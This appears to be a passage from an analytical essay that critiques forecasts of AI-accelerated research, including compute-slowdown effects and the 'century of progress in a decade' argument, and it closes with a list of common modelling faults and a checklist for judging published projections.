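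OpenAI's spending forecasts imply that computing power grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. The slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones. If the growth rate of task length halves in 2028, a milestone that the old trend would have reached in 2030 arrives in 2032, and one that it would have reached in 2033 arrives in 2038 (own arithmetic). Requiring a higher success rate also lengthens the delay, because it makes the milestone more distant. For month-long tasks, the delay is four years at a 50% success rate and seven years at 80%.

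In the paper's own checks, adding human researchers makes little difference to the forecast, but changing the relationship between training computation and task length changes it considerably. The main forecast assumes that each doubling of computation multiplies task length by the same factor. Results from two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, fit this assumption reasonably well, though the gains seemed to level off slightly at the top. A curve that allows for this levelling off fits only a little better, explaining 97% of the variation within groups instead of 95%, but it raises the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

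The model's assumption that software cannot drive self-sustaining acceleration has no such check. Its results are therefore forecasts of what happens if AI labour does not greatly speed up research. If feedback instead reached a loop strength of 0.5, algorithms would eventually improve as fast with half the growth in computing power as they would with full growth and no feedback. If algorithms normally contribute half of the growth in task length, halving the growth in computing power would then reduce the growth in task length by a quarter instead of a half (own arithmetic).

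### A century of progress in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI would probably bring a century of technological progress across the whole economy in less than ten years. Its main reason is that total research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labour. If human cognitive labour grows by 4% a year, AI cognitive labour multiplies by about 20 every year (own arithmetic). Once the two are similar in size, their total would start to grow at close to the AI rate.

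The trend-years formula gives the margin for error in this argument. The table shows how fast effort would have to grow to produce 100 trend-years of progress in ten years, if effort had previously grown by 4% a year. The last two columns assume that only cognitive labour grows and that ρ is zero. Labour's weight is 80% in one column, close to its share in American research organisations, and one-third in the other, as in the worked example for AI laboratories (own arithmetic).

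| λ | Required yearly growth of all effort | Of labour, with an 80% weight | Of labour, with a one-third weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0-fold | 2.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 0.75 | 2.2-fold | 2.7-fold | 11-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 21-fold |
| 0.3 | 4.4-fold | 6.4-fold | 87-fold |

With the higher weight on labour, the margin is very large. AI labour could grow at a third of its present yearly factor and still produce the century of progress, even with heavy duplication. With the lower weight, no margin remains once λ falls to 0.5. The conclusion holds if either the weight on labour or λ is pessimistic, but not if both are.

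A stronger objection is that the model caps research effort if ρ is negative. The cap depends on equipment, experiments and other inputs that AI labour can't replace. If these inputs keep growing by 4% a year and λ is 0.75, unlimited AI labour would bring at most 28 years of progress in the decade at ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, or 70 with an 80% weight on labour. At ρ = −0.2, the limits are 58 and 166 years (own arithmetic). AI might raise the cap by building equipment faster, but forecasting this would require evidence about robots and factories as well as AI models.

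MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this objection. They expect less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as particle physics and drug development, than in mathematics or computer science. An average over all technology hides this difference, which matters because a century of progress in mathematics alone would affect the world very differently from a century of progress in every field.

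Their growth rate for AI is also uncertain. They estimate that the computation used in notable training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, but the 90% interval for recent years is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold. Because their margin is large, this uncertainty matters less than it would for Tadepalli, whose efficiency returns are only 7% above the threshold.

### Common faults

Forecasters often put a range around their own best guess and treat it as the range of the evidence. Its width then reflects their confidence, and the simulation may leave out estimates they consider implausible. They would get a better range by starting from the published estimates, including those they reject, and explaining why they left any out.

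Many simulations draw inputs independently even when the inputs are related. Tadepalli's software share, s, is algorithmic progress divided by the sum of algorithmic progress and growth in computation, so s should rise when algorithms improve faster. Algorithmic progress of 0.42 would give a share of 0.22, and 2.02 would give 0.57 (own arithmetic), but the simulation can combine the slowest progress with the highest share. The low index of s suggests that this has little effect on the 49%. The problem is more serious when related inputs rank near the top.

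A simulation can run thousands of draws and still test only one functional form. The curve in the computing-power forecast and the ceiling on research effort each changed a conclusion more than most inputs did. Using several models helps only if they differ in the assumption under dispute. If three models all assume that labour and computing power can easily substitute for each other, that assumption alone will make their results on bottlenecks agree.

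Forecasters can also count the same gain twice. Until August, the AI Futures Project calibrated its model as if present progress came from people alone, then added AI's contribution. Since AI was already speeding up the progress in the data, this made the forecast dates too early. Double counting is also a risk when forecasters multiply several sources of progress together. MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply 4.5-fold growth in training computation by a threefold gain from training algorithms and another threefold gain from later improvements, and conclude that AI capabilities improve as if computation grew more than 30-fold a year. The product is right only if the two threefold gains don't overlap, and the second is an informal estimate by Anthropic.

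Summary scores can also depend on how the forecaster averages. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the real pace of progress with the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario. Progress was at 58% to 66% of the predicted pace when averaged by category, and 75% to 84% when averaged over individual predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred the lower figures, but later data moved their estimate to about 75%.

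### A checklist for published projections

- What exactly is the conclusion, and what baseline do its multipliers use?
- Does each input have a source, and does its range include estimates the author disagrees with?
- Which input, moved within its range, is enough to change the conclusion? Which pairs are?
- Do related inputs move together, and does the model still fit past data after a change?
- Does the conclusion hold with scarcer computing power, and with stronger or weaker feedback?
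- Could any gain from AI already be in the trend to which the author adds it?
- If the projection gives a percentage, is it a forecast or a share of simulated cases?
- How well did earlier versions predict what has happened since?
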